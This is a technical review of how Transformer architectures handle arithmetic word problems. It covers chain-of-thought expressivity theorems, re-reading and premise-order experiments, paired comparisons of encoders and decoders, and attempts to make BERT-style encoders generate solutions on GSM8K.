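Decoders have since come close to the highest possible score on GSM8K. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Xu, Tao and colleagues later added a test of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from July 2024, which solved 93.4% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the problems are faulty, so the dataset leaves little room to compare newer models. *DIMSUM* (2025) calls large language models' performance on GSM8K impressive, but cites evidence that changing the names or numbers in a problem can lower it.

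Leading laboratories often do not publish the architectures of their commercial models. Even in 2022, Wei and colleagues could only presume the sizes of the GPT-3 models they tested. Recent scores are therefore better evidence for the value of writing out steps than for any particular attention pattern.

### A four-step problem in one pass and in several

Cobbe and colleagues include a problem about Mrs. Lim, who milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 in the evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. After selling some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon, she has 24 gallons left. Her revenue takes four steps to calculate:

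1. 68 − 18 = 50 gallons this morning
2. 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons in total
3. 200 − 24 = 176 gallons sold
4. 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars

A model that has to answer immediately runs through its layers once before it produces the first digit of 616. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a model that follows these steps must compute the 50 in one group of layers, the 200 in a later group, and so on. If each step took four layers, a 12-layer model would run out after the third step. This limit applies equally to BERT with an answer head and to GPT, because bidirectional attention does not add layers.

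When a decoder writes out the solution, it only has to work out 68 − 18 before it writes 50. The 50 is now part of the text, so the next pass can use it from the first layer. Each of the four steps needs only four layers, so the same 12-layer model can finish the problem. It needs many more passes, one for every token, but no single pass has to contain the whole calculation.

Counting the steps makes this problem look harder than it is. The revenue also equals (68 + 82 + 68 − 18 − 24) × 3.50, and a network can add several numbers in parallel, so two stages would be enough. A single pass is limited by how much of a calculation can happen in parallel, which is not the same as the number of operations.

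Results on two parts of MAWPS fit this explanation. On problems with one operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% both with and without written steps. On problems with several steps, writing them out raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The failure of the dots also fits, since dots give the model more positions to process but no intermediate results to reuse.

### What the theorems prove

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, turned this argument into theorems about two tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To give every number its own token, they use arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. With $p=11$, a written solution might be

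$$(2+3)\times4-1=5\times4-1=9-1=8$$

where 5 × 4 becomes 9 because 20 leaves a remainder of 9. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest.

The negative result concerns Transformers that answer in one pass. For any number of layers $L$ and any polynomial limit on the length of the model's vectors, there is some input length $n$ for which no Transformer within those limits can correctly evaluate every expression of up to $n$ tokens. The same holds for large enough systems of equations.

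The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with order $\log n$ bits of precision and that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve if each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ contains problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve if the number of layers can grow with $\log n$. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger, but no one has proved it. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, while both tasks are at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹.

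A small decoder can solve both tasks by writing out the steps. Five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, with vectors whose length does not depend on the size of the problem. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's effective depth, which grows with the length of the solution because each written token goes back into the first layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the number of written tokens affects what a decoder can compute. Let $t(n)$ be the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that decoders can solve this way. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

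$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

The left side contains the problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of operations proportional to $t(n)$. A decoder can imitate the machine by writing one token per operation. The right side contains the problems the machine can solve with memory proportional to $t(n)+\log n$. The table also gives a separate upper bound on running time, roughly $t(n)^2+n^2$.

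| Tokens written before the answer | What decoders can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state with each symbol it reads, much as a person tracks which of five cups hides a ball while someone shuffles them. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a one-pass Transformer cannot simulate every finite automaton on inputs of every length.

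Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume a somewhat idealised decoder. Each attention component spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, a token cannot attend to itself, and the model can normalise chosen parts of a vector separately. They again assume precision that grows with $\log n$. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a constant number of bits of precision. It shows that a Transformer of constant depth that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

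The limit on a single pass applies whether attention runs in one direction or both. Feng and colleagues note that the bound they use was proved for encoders in earlier work and extends to decoders. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related bound for encoders with fixed precision, and according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place Transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their construction for escaping the limit with a decoder also works, with small changes, for an encoder-decoder. Ewer and colleagues' encoder, which wrote its output one token at a time, and masked models that write solutions all run many passes, while BERT with an answer head runs only one.

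These theorems concern what a Transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not what it will learn in training, so Feng and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the two tasks and on two problems from computer science textbooks. Accuracy mostly stayed below 60% when the models answered directly, but models given enough examples with the steps written out learned to solve the problems. The theorems also concern inputs of growing length, whereas GSM8K's solutions never exceed eight steps, so the theorems do not rule out that a deep enough model could solve all of GSM8K in one pass.

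### Repeating the question

A decoder that writes its steps still reads the problem from left to right. If reading this way made it misunderstand many problems, giving it the problem twice should help. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method called Re-Reading. The prompt gives the problem, then the words "Read the question again:", then the problem once more. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

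| Model | Not asked for steps | With repetition | Asked for steps | With repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.8 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.6 | 13.5 | 49.7 | 56.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 19.5 | 24.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 77.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 93.8 |

Repeating the problem helped in every row, but usually by only a point or two. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, it added 5.3 points, while writing the steps added 39.5. Asking ChatGPT for steps made little difference, probably because it often wrote them anyway.

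The results were less consistent on other arithmetic datasets. Repetition raised Llama-2-70B's score on SVAMP from 56.6% to 63.6% without steps, but lowered ChatGPT's score on AQuA from 63.8% to 59.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then fell. Xu and colleagues suggest that many copies make a model more likely to repeat the question instead of answering it.

Repeating the problem may help partly by keeping the model's output tied to it, and not only by letting the model attend to later words. When ChatGPT wrote out steps, repeating the problem raised its score only from 78.8% to 79.4%, or about eight problems. Repeating it with an instruction to read it again raised the score to 80.6%. Repetition also increased the share of attention that Llama-2 gave to the problem while writing its solution, from 0.32 to 0.40.

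The tests by Leviathan and colleagues come closest to a replication on newer models, and in them the benefit mostly vanished once models reasoned in writing. The tests included GSM8K, and the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The gain was especially large on an artificial task in which a model reads 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. A second copy is especially useful there because the requested position appears only after the list. A word problem with four or five numbers has much less to search through.

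*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images, by repeating both the image and the question. It does not cover arithmetic.

### Changing the order of the sentences

Word problems usually present their facts in the order a solver needs them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested the effect of changing that order. They took GSM8K problems with at least five sentences, left the last sentence in place, and rearranged the others without changing the correct answer. The resulting test, R-GSM, has 220 pairs of problems. The last column of the table includes only problems the model solved in their original order.

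| Model | Original order | New order | New order, if solved originally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 | 89.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 | 64.9 |

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses 10 bills on the way home. At home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. He starts with 50 bills, has 40 after the loss and 20 after spending half. Those 20 bills are worth $400, which triples to $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The rearranged version mentions the loss last. All four models failed on it, and the incorrect solution that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290. Overlooking the order of events caused 45% of the errors that GPT-4-turbo made only on rearranged problems.

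These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change in order, because Chen and colleagues found candidates for R-GSM by rearranging each problem until a model failed. Some of the new versions may also be harder for people. *DIMSUM* argues that readers use the order of clauses to infer how events are related, so moving a clause can change what they conclude. A person might also assume that Thomas lost the bills last.

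Chen and colleagues name left-to-right processing, the training objective and the training data as possible causes, but do not decide between them. Even with the causal mask, a decoder can attend to the lost bills while writing the solution, because the whole problem comes before the first written step.

Their tests on logic puzzles are further evidence that the mask is not the only cause. Each puzzle needs a chain of rules such as "if A, then B", and all four models did best when the rules appeared in the order of the proof. With 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 84.0% when the order was exactly reversed, and to 76.0% in a partly shuffled order that was closer to the original. PaLM 2-L instead did worst with the reversed rules, at 57.5%, compared with 74.5% in the partly shuffled order. If both models process text from left to right, the mask alone cannot explain why they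 differ.

Changing the training data is another way to test the explanation. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* trains decoders on logically equivalent arrangements of the same problem to make them less sensitive to order. The attention mask stays the same, so any improvement must come from the data.

In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) examined the vectors of 16 newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A typical problem lists F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant rules and asks for G(F(3)). Each model received 100 problems, each in the same 50 arrangements. Tao averaged the vectors for each arrangement across problems, then compared the distances between these averages with the variation among problems in the same arrangement.

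Tao found that models whose vectors differed more clearly between orderings of the same problem tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.73 on two-step problems and 0.62 on three-step ones. A decoder can evidently keep track of the order in which it read the rules and still combine them correctly. The correlations do not establish that tracking the order improves accuracy, and the one for three-step problems was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size.

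## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Comparing BERTGen with GPT-2 could not separate the effects of attention, training objective and data. In 2025, several research groups compared encoders and decoders they trained on the same text. Most of their tests cover ordinary language, but a few include GSM8K.

### The Ettin pairs

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same layers, training data and learning schedule. They differ only in attention (bidirectional or causal) and objective (masked or next-token). The researchers trained most of the models on 2 trillion tokens, but the largest pair on only about 667 billion because they ran short of computing time.

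Weller and colleagues also tried turning finished encoders into decoders, and vice versa, by continuing to train them on the opposite objective. This cross-objective training lasted 50 billion tokens, except for the largest pair, which trained for about a third of that.

The table gives results for the two largest sizes. In MNLI, a model receives two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The retrieval score, from a set of web searches called MS MARCO, is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. The last column is the average score on ten tasks that developers normally use to test decoders.

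| Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 400M | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Decoder, 400M | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder, 400M | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder, 400M | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| Encoder, 1B | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| Decoder, 1B | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder, 1B | 89.0 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder, 1B | 90.5 | 40.8 | 52.2 |

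The encoders did better on MNLI and retrieval at every size. The decoders did better on the generative tasks, where their lead grew from 1.3 points at 17 million parameters to 8.3 points at 1 billion.

On MNLI, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3%, while decoders retrained with masking scored 87.6% at the same size and 89.0% at 1 billion parameters. The comparison with the larger decoder is less fair, because the encoder had trained on about three times as much text and probably used slightly more computation in total.

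A short period of masked training did not give a decoder all the abilities of an encoder. It brought the largest decoder almost level with the encoder on retrieval but lowered the decoder's score on MNLI. On MNLI, the encoder retrained as a decoder also did better than the decoder retrained as an encoder.

### How the encoders took the generative tasks

To generate text with an encoder, Weller and colleagues placed three mask symbols and an end token after the prompt. The encoder predicts the first masked token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With only one mask before the end token, the encoder would be more likely to predict a word that finishes the text. For two tasks, the researchers had to change how they handled the end token because the encoders were poor at predicting where a text should stop. They think the method could be improved.

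Eight of the ten tasks offer answer options, so a model mostly has to give the right option a high probability rather than write its own answer. TriviaQA requires a written answer, usually a short fact recalled from memory, and the largest decoder scored 29.3% on it while the encoder scored 7.6%. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, the encoder was half a point ahead.

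Weller and colleagues write that encoders also beat decoders on SciQ, a set of science questions. This seems to be a mistake, because they swapped the decoders' scores for SciQ and another task in one of their tables. In their separate table of decoder results, the largest decoder scores 93.8% on SciQ, compared with 64.5% for the encoder.

None of these tests measures arithmetic. Weller and colleagues ran GSM8K on only two models, both with 1 billion parameters. The decoder solved 32.0% of the problems and the encoder retrained as a decoder solved 18.9%. They did not test an encoder without this retraining.

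The retrained encoder scored 37.0% on questions from MMLU, against the decoder's 27.0%, so general weakness is unlikely to explain its low GSM8K score. A simpler explanation is that it had less practice predicting the next token, with fewer than 20 billion tokens of this training compared with the decoder's roughly 667 billion. The GSM8K result is evidence that brief retraining is not enough to make an encoder good at writing solutions, but it does not show that masked training harms arithmetic.

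### Next-token training as preparation for an encoder

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, 2025) gave every model bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, regardless of how it was pretrained. Their models had up to 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows results for the models with 610 million parameters, with 40% of tokens hidden during masked training. Each figure is an average over three datasets.

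| Pretraining | Sentence classification | Recognising names | Questions about a passage | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| Next-token only | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| Next-token for a quarter, then masked | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| Next-token for half, then masked | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |

Models pretrained to predict the next token still scored lower than masked models after fine-tuning with bidirectional attention. The gap was largest on questions about a passage, though much of it came from ReCoRD, a dataset where the model has to find the name missing from a statement. The masked model scored 39.9 on ReCoRD and the next-token model 0.4. On SQuAD, the scores were 77.8 and 69.4. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the next-token models had little time to learn to use later words.

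Combining the objectives gave the best results. A model that spent the first quarter of its training on next-token prediction had the highest average in all four columns, although its lead in retrieval was within the margin of error. Splitting the training evenly between the objectives was less reliable and lowered the average for questions about a passage.

Next-token models also learned faster at the start. After 5,000 of the 42,000 steps, they averaged 78.6% on sentence classification, compared with 72.5% for masked models. This is likely because next-token training computes a loss at every position, while masked training computes it only at the hidden tokens.

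These results seem to contradict Ettin, where decoders retrained with masking still did worse than encoders. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-token training helped in the other study because 100 billion tokens is a small amount of data, which favours the objective that lets a model learn more from each token.

The share of training that uses masking may matter too. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a finished next-token model another 2,000 steps of masked training, it scored 78.2% on MNLI, compared with 82.9% for a masked model given the same extra training. After 22,000 extra steps, the former next-token model led by 84.0% to 83.3%. Those steps covered about 52 billion tokens, roughly half as much text as the original training. Ettin's retraining was a far smaller share, with 50 billion tokens following up to 2 trillion.

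Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, instead started from pretrained encoders, adapting ModernBERT and its French counterpart to medical text. One version of each model trained with masking throughout. The other switched to causal attention and next-token prediction, then returned to masking for a tenth as many tokens. Both versions trained on the same text for the same number of steps.

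The detour raised the smaller French model's average over eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. The larger French model gained 1.2 points, and the English models gained between 0.3 and 0.8. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English models gained less because their original training had already included medical text.

The researchers froze parts of the smaller French model, which has 22 layers, to find where the benefit arose. Freezing the lowest eight layers during the next-token phase reduced the average to 59.3, close to that of masked training alone. Freezing seven middle layers reduced it only to 61.2, as did freezing the lowest layers after the next-token phase. This suggests that next-token training improved the early processing of words, and that the later masked training did not undo the improvement. But the researchers did not freeze the same layers in the masked version,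 so some of the drop could come from training fewer of the lower layers.

### Separating the objective from the attention pattern

In all three studies, the attention pattern and the objective changed together. The mixed training schedules show that what a model learns under causal attention can help it as an encoder, but not whether the benefit came from predicting the next token, from receiving a loss at every position, or from having no access to the words to the right.

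The second explanation could be tested by training with next-token prediction but counting the loss at only 30% of positions. If the advantage disappeared, the number of predictions would be the likely cause. Ewer and colleagues' next-token encoder is closer to a test of attention, but it was small and they did not give it word problems.

Encoder-decoders offer another comparison. They can read the problem with bidirectional attention and still learn by next-token prediction.

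### Google DeepMind's encoder-decoders

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, compared the two designs at five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Both trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from the same collection. The decoder learned to predict every token in a sequence of 2,048. For the encoder-decoder, the researchers cut each sequence in half. Its encoder read the first 1,024 tokens with bidirectional attention, and its decoder predicted the rest. With $k$ tokens in the first part and $n$ in total, the loss is

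$$L_{\text{prefix}}=-\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is the causal loss without its first $k$ terms. The encoder-decoder therefore trained on only half as many predictions. It also needed about half as much computation as a decoder with the same number of parameters, since each token passes through either the encoder or the decoder.

The researchers then instruction-tuned the models, fine-tuning them on many tasks phrased as requests. They also tuned a version of each decoder that could use bidirectional attention over the request while writing its answer from left to right. The table shows average scores over a set of tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

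| Parameters | Encoder-decoder, before tuning | Decoder, before tuning | Encoder-decoder, after tuning | Decoder, after tuning | Decoder with bidirectional input, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 18.1 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| 1B | 18.8 | 24.4 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| 2B | 19.4 | 26.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

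Before tuning, the encoder-decoders were far behind the ordinary decoders and barely improved with size, but after tuning they were ahead at four of the five sizes. Zhang and colleagues think the decoders' early lead came mostly from the similarity between their pretraining and the tests, not from greater ability. Testing an encoder-decoder straight after pretraining can therefore underestimate its ability.

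The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of attention, because the two decoders started from the same pretrained weights and were tuned on the same data. Bidirectional attention over the input added between 2.3 and 6.4 points. With worked examples in the prompt, it raised scores at four sizes but lowered them by 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the consistent direction is more informative than any single gap. Decoders with bidirectional input also beat the encoder-decoders at every size in the table, so the benefit did not require a separate encoder.

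These averages include GSM8K, but the researchers show results for individual tasks only in graphs, without exact numbers. The averages are a poor guide to GSM8K performance because they also include translation and factual recall, and the better design varied by task. After tuning, for example, the encoder-decoders were well ahead on a difficult test of sentence inference, but the decoders were better at science questions.

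### Bidirectional attention over a GSM8K problem

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2024), in *Bitune*, give GSM8K scores for a similar change to existing decoders. In their method, the model processes the problem twice, once with causal attention and once with bidirectional attention. Each layer then mixes the two sets of keys:

$$K=(1-\alpha)\,K_{\text{causal}}+\alpha\,K_{\text{bidirectional}}$$

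It mixes the values in the same way, and training sets the proportion α separately for keys and values in each layer. The decoder then writes its solution from left to right as usual, attending to the mixed keys and values. The keys and values for the story can therefore reflect the question, as they can in an encoder.

Bitune uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It has a separate set of these matrices for each pass. The table compares Bitune with ordinary LoRA after training on GSM8K. Each figure is an average over three runs.

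| Decoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Bitune |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 58.6 | 59.2 |

All five models improved, by 1.5 points on average. That is similar to what repeating the problem in the prompt usually added.

Some of the gain may come from the extra parameters, because Bitune trains twice as many additional parameters as the LoRA models in this table. Kopiczko and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, where doubling the size of ordinary LoRA made little difference. They also replaced the bidirectional pass with another causal one. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy was 70.4% with LoRA, 71.1% with two causal passes and 72.7% with full Bitune, so most of the improvement depended on bidirectional attention. They did not repeat these checks on GSM8K.

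The Bitune paper also includes two answers to a GSM8K problem from versions of Llama-3-8B tuned on general instructions. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model tuned with ordinary LoRA calculated 16 − (3 + 4) = 9 and gave her earnings as $9. The Bitune model multiplied the 9 eggs by $2 and got $18. The example fits the idea that Bitune made better use of the question, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence.

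### What carries over to numerical problems

The comprehension results are most relevant to solvers such as DeductReasoner, which use an encoder's vectors to choose quantities. Choosing 26 and 9 from the cookie problem resembles finding an answer in a passage, because in both the question determines which parts of the text matter. Masked pretraining had its largest advantage on that kind of task. But choosing quantities also involves labelling individual words, as does recognising names, where next-token pretraining did as well as masked pretraining. None of the five studies tested its models on DROP, SVAMP or Math23K, so the size of any advantage on those datasets is unknown.

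General comprehension scores are a poor guide to how well a model writes out solutions. Ettin's retrained encoder did better than the decoder on MMLU questions and much worse on GSM8K. The evidence for bidirectional attention over the input is more direct, because Kopiczko and colleagues measured its effect on GSM8K itself. However, the gains were small and came from models that had learned to write through next-token training.

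The published Ettin models would allow a direct test of how well encoders and decoders read word problems. Researchers could put an encoder and a decoder of the same size into DeductReasoner in turn, train both on the same problems and compare their accuracy on SVAMP. Running the decoder with and without bidirectional attention would help separate the effect of the attention mask from the effect of pretraining.

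## Turning an existing BERT into a text generator

Weller and colleagues got encoders to write by retraining them to predict the next token. A pretrained BERT can also generate text by filling in masked tokens, the task it was pretrained on. A program places mask tokens after the question, has BERT fill in a few of them, and runs it again with those words in the input. Two experiments from 2026 tested this approach, one on BERT and RoBERTa and the other on ModernBERT. Both kept the encoder's architecture and its bidirectional attention.

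### Committing the most confident predictions

Amador Díaz López's procedure starts with a visible prompt followed by N masked positions. On each pass, BERT predicts a token for every position still masked, and the probability of its top choice serves as its confidence. The program permanently fixes the tokens predicted with the most confidence, then runs BERT again.

A cosine schedule determines how many tokens to commit. With T passes in total, the number of positions still masked after pass t is

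$$r_t=\text{round}\left[N\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)\right]$$

With eight blanks and four passes, the program commits one token in each of the first two passes and three in each of the last two, leaving 7, 6, 3 and then 0 blanks. It commits fewer tokens early because the first predictions are based on the least text.

Mask-Predict can mask a word again and replace it, but this program never revises a committed token. If BERT commits a wrong intermediate result in a solution, the mistake remains in the input for every later prediction.

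### How much text frozen BERT can restore

Amador Díaz López first ran the procedure on the smaller BERT model without further training. The test used 16 passes on 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. The table shows how often BERT recovered the exact original token and how much of its output was repeated four-token sequences.

| Share of tokens hidden | Recovered (%) | Repeated sequences (%) |
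|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61.0 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| 45% | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 62.4 |

When 60% of the tokens were masked, four times the share used in training, BERT still recovered about a quarter of them. When all of them were masked, it mostly repeated itself. GPT-2 assigned this repetitive text the lowest perplexity of all, so low perplexity under another language model is a poor sign of quality here.

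The order in which the program committed BERT's predictions made a modest difference. With 45% of the tokens hidden, BERT recovered 37.5% when the program committed the most confident predictions first, 34.4% when it worked from left to right, and 33.6% when it chose positions at random.

### Writing the answer to a multiple-choice question

Amador Díaz López tested whether BERT can answer questions, which restoring a passage does not require, using 500 questions each from MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The prompt contains the question and four options, followed by blanks where BERT has to write out the text of an option. A program then matches the output to an option if the two are identical, or otherwise to the most similar option if the similarity is at least 0.5 and no other option ties with it. Any other output is unmatched and counts as wrong.

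Fine-tuning used about 100,000 examples with the answer masked and the question and options visible. A lighter method called BitFit trained only parts of the output layer and the bias terms, which are constants added within each layer. The table shows ARC-Easy results in percent. The last column is the share of correct answers among outputs that matched an option.

| Model | Correct | Unmatched | Correct among matched |
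|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 11.0 | 71.4 | 38 |
| BERT, BitFit | 25.2 | 12.8 | 29 |
| BERT, fully fine-tuned | 28.2 | 8.8 | 31 |
| Larger BERT, fully fine-tuned | 30.4 | 9.8 | 34 |
| Larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 44.2 | 5.2 | 47 |

Frozen BERT scored 11.0%, far below the 25% average expected from guessing randomly among the options, because most of its outputs didn't match any option. When an output did match one, it was correct 38% of the time.

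Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught BERT mainly to write one of the options, not to choose better between them. But the 38% comes from only 143 outputs, which may have been for the easier questions. BERT was also given two more blanks than there were words in the correct answer, which may have favoured options of the right length. Amador Díaz López also ran tests with a fixed number of blanks, but the paper gives no scores for them.

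After full fine-tuning, BERT answered 141 of the 500 questions correctly, while guessing would average 125. This is weak evidence that it could answer any of them without guessing. Its MMLU score rose from 4.2% to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing.

BERT may contain knowledge that doesn't show up in the text it generates. To test this, Amador Díaz López used frozen BERT to score each answer option instead of generating an answer, masking the option's tokens and adding up the log-probabilities BERT assigned to them. The highest accuracy was 31.4% on ARC-Easy and 23.8% on MMLU, so BERT had little knowledge that a better generation method could have revealed.

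RoBERTa did much better than a BERT model of similar size. Part of its lead could come from the program, which let RoBERTa use its whole vocabulary but blocked BERT from using word pieces that continue a word, so BERT could not write any word or number that its tokenizer splits up. But RoBERTa also led by 41.2% to 29.6% when the models only scored the options without writing anything, so most of its advantage was probably there before fine-tuning.

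A version of RoBERTa trained on reading-comprehension exams got 49.0% of the ARC-Easy questions right with its own answer head. When Amador Díaz López attached RoBERTa's original output layer and had the model write the answers, it got 0.4%. The exam training had changed the encoder, and the old output layer apparently no longer fitted the encoder's vectors. Fine-tuning the combination raised its score to 41.8%.

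The same method also produced longer text. Fine-tuning raised BERT's score for paraphrasing questions from 0.101 to 0.583 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference. DiffusionBERT, an earlier BERT trained specifically as a diffusion model, scored 0.585. The fine-tuned BERT was further behind on BLEU, with 0.163 against 0.242. The two systems also differed in training and decoding. A paraphrase can reuse many words from the original question, but the solution to a word problem usually needs numbers that the problem does not contain.

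### Writing a rationale before the answer

Writing out steps helped large decoders so much that an obvious next test is to have BERT write its reasoning before its answer. Amador Díaz López tried this and found that BERT had more to write but its final answers did not improve. The paper reports this in one sentence, without scores, the prompt or the length of the rationales, so it is hard to tell how thorough the test was.

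The failure has several plausible causes. A rationale adds many blanks, and frozen BERT recovered far fewer tokens as the share of hidden tokens grew. Any wrong word would also stay in the text permanently.

The order in which the program commits tokens could matter too. If it masked the rationale and the answer together, it might have committed the answer first, because the options are visible in the prompt and easy to copy. The rationale could then no longer affect the answer. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning steps written after the answer did not help LaMDA.

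Writing steps also lowered the GSM8K scores of the decoders that Wei and colleagues tested with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result is not specific to masked models. This BERT has 110 million parameters, and a decoder of that size might have failed in the same way. ARC-Easy and MMLU also depend largely on knowledge, which a rationale cannot supply if the model lacks it.

### ModernBERT-Chat on GSM8K

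Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *dLLM*, tested written solutions to word problems directly. They started with ModernBERT, which comes in versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters (*Finally, a Replacement for BERT*, 2024). They fine-tuned both for ten passes through two collections of instructions and responses. They used a masked diffusion loss, which hides anywhere from none to all of the response, and always left the instruction visible.

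The resulting models write by filling in blanks. According to the model card for dllm-hub's *ModernBERT-large-chat-v0.1*, the program by default adds 128 mask symbols in two blocks of 64 and finishes the left block before starting the right one. Within a block, it commits to one token per pass, at a randomly chosen position. In the card's sample problem, Lily runs for 4 hours at 12 kilometres an hour and then at 6, and the question is how far she gets in 8 hours. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72 kilometres. If the whole solution fits into the first block, the program may have to commit to the 72 before the 48 and the 24 are in the text. It is unclear whether the GSM8K tests used these settings.

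The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and MMLU. Qwen1.5-0.5B is an Alibaba decoder with about half a billion parameters.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Chat, smaller | 3.6 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| ModernBERT-Chat, larger | 9.3 | 3.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 22.0 | 3.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 11.3 | 2.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 22.9 |
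| GPT-2-medium | 2.1 | 1.4 | 22.9 |

The larger ModernBERT-Chat solved some multi-step problems, so a BERT-style encoder can write correct solutions after fine-tuning alone. However, it solved fewer than half as many as Qwen1.5-0.5B. ModernBERT-Chat's lead on MATH means little, because every model in the table failed on more than 96% of those problems. Its lead over GPT-2 is larger, but the comparison is not quite fair because neither GPT-2 model was trained on instructions.

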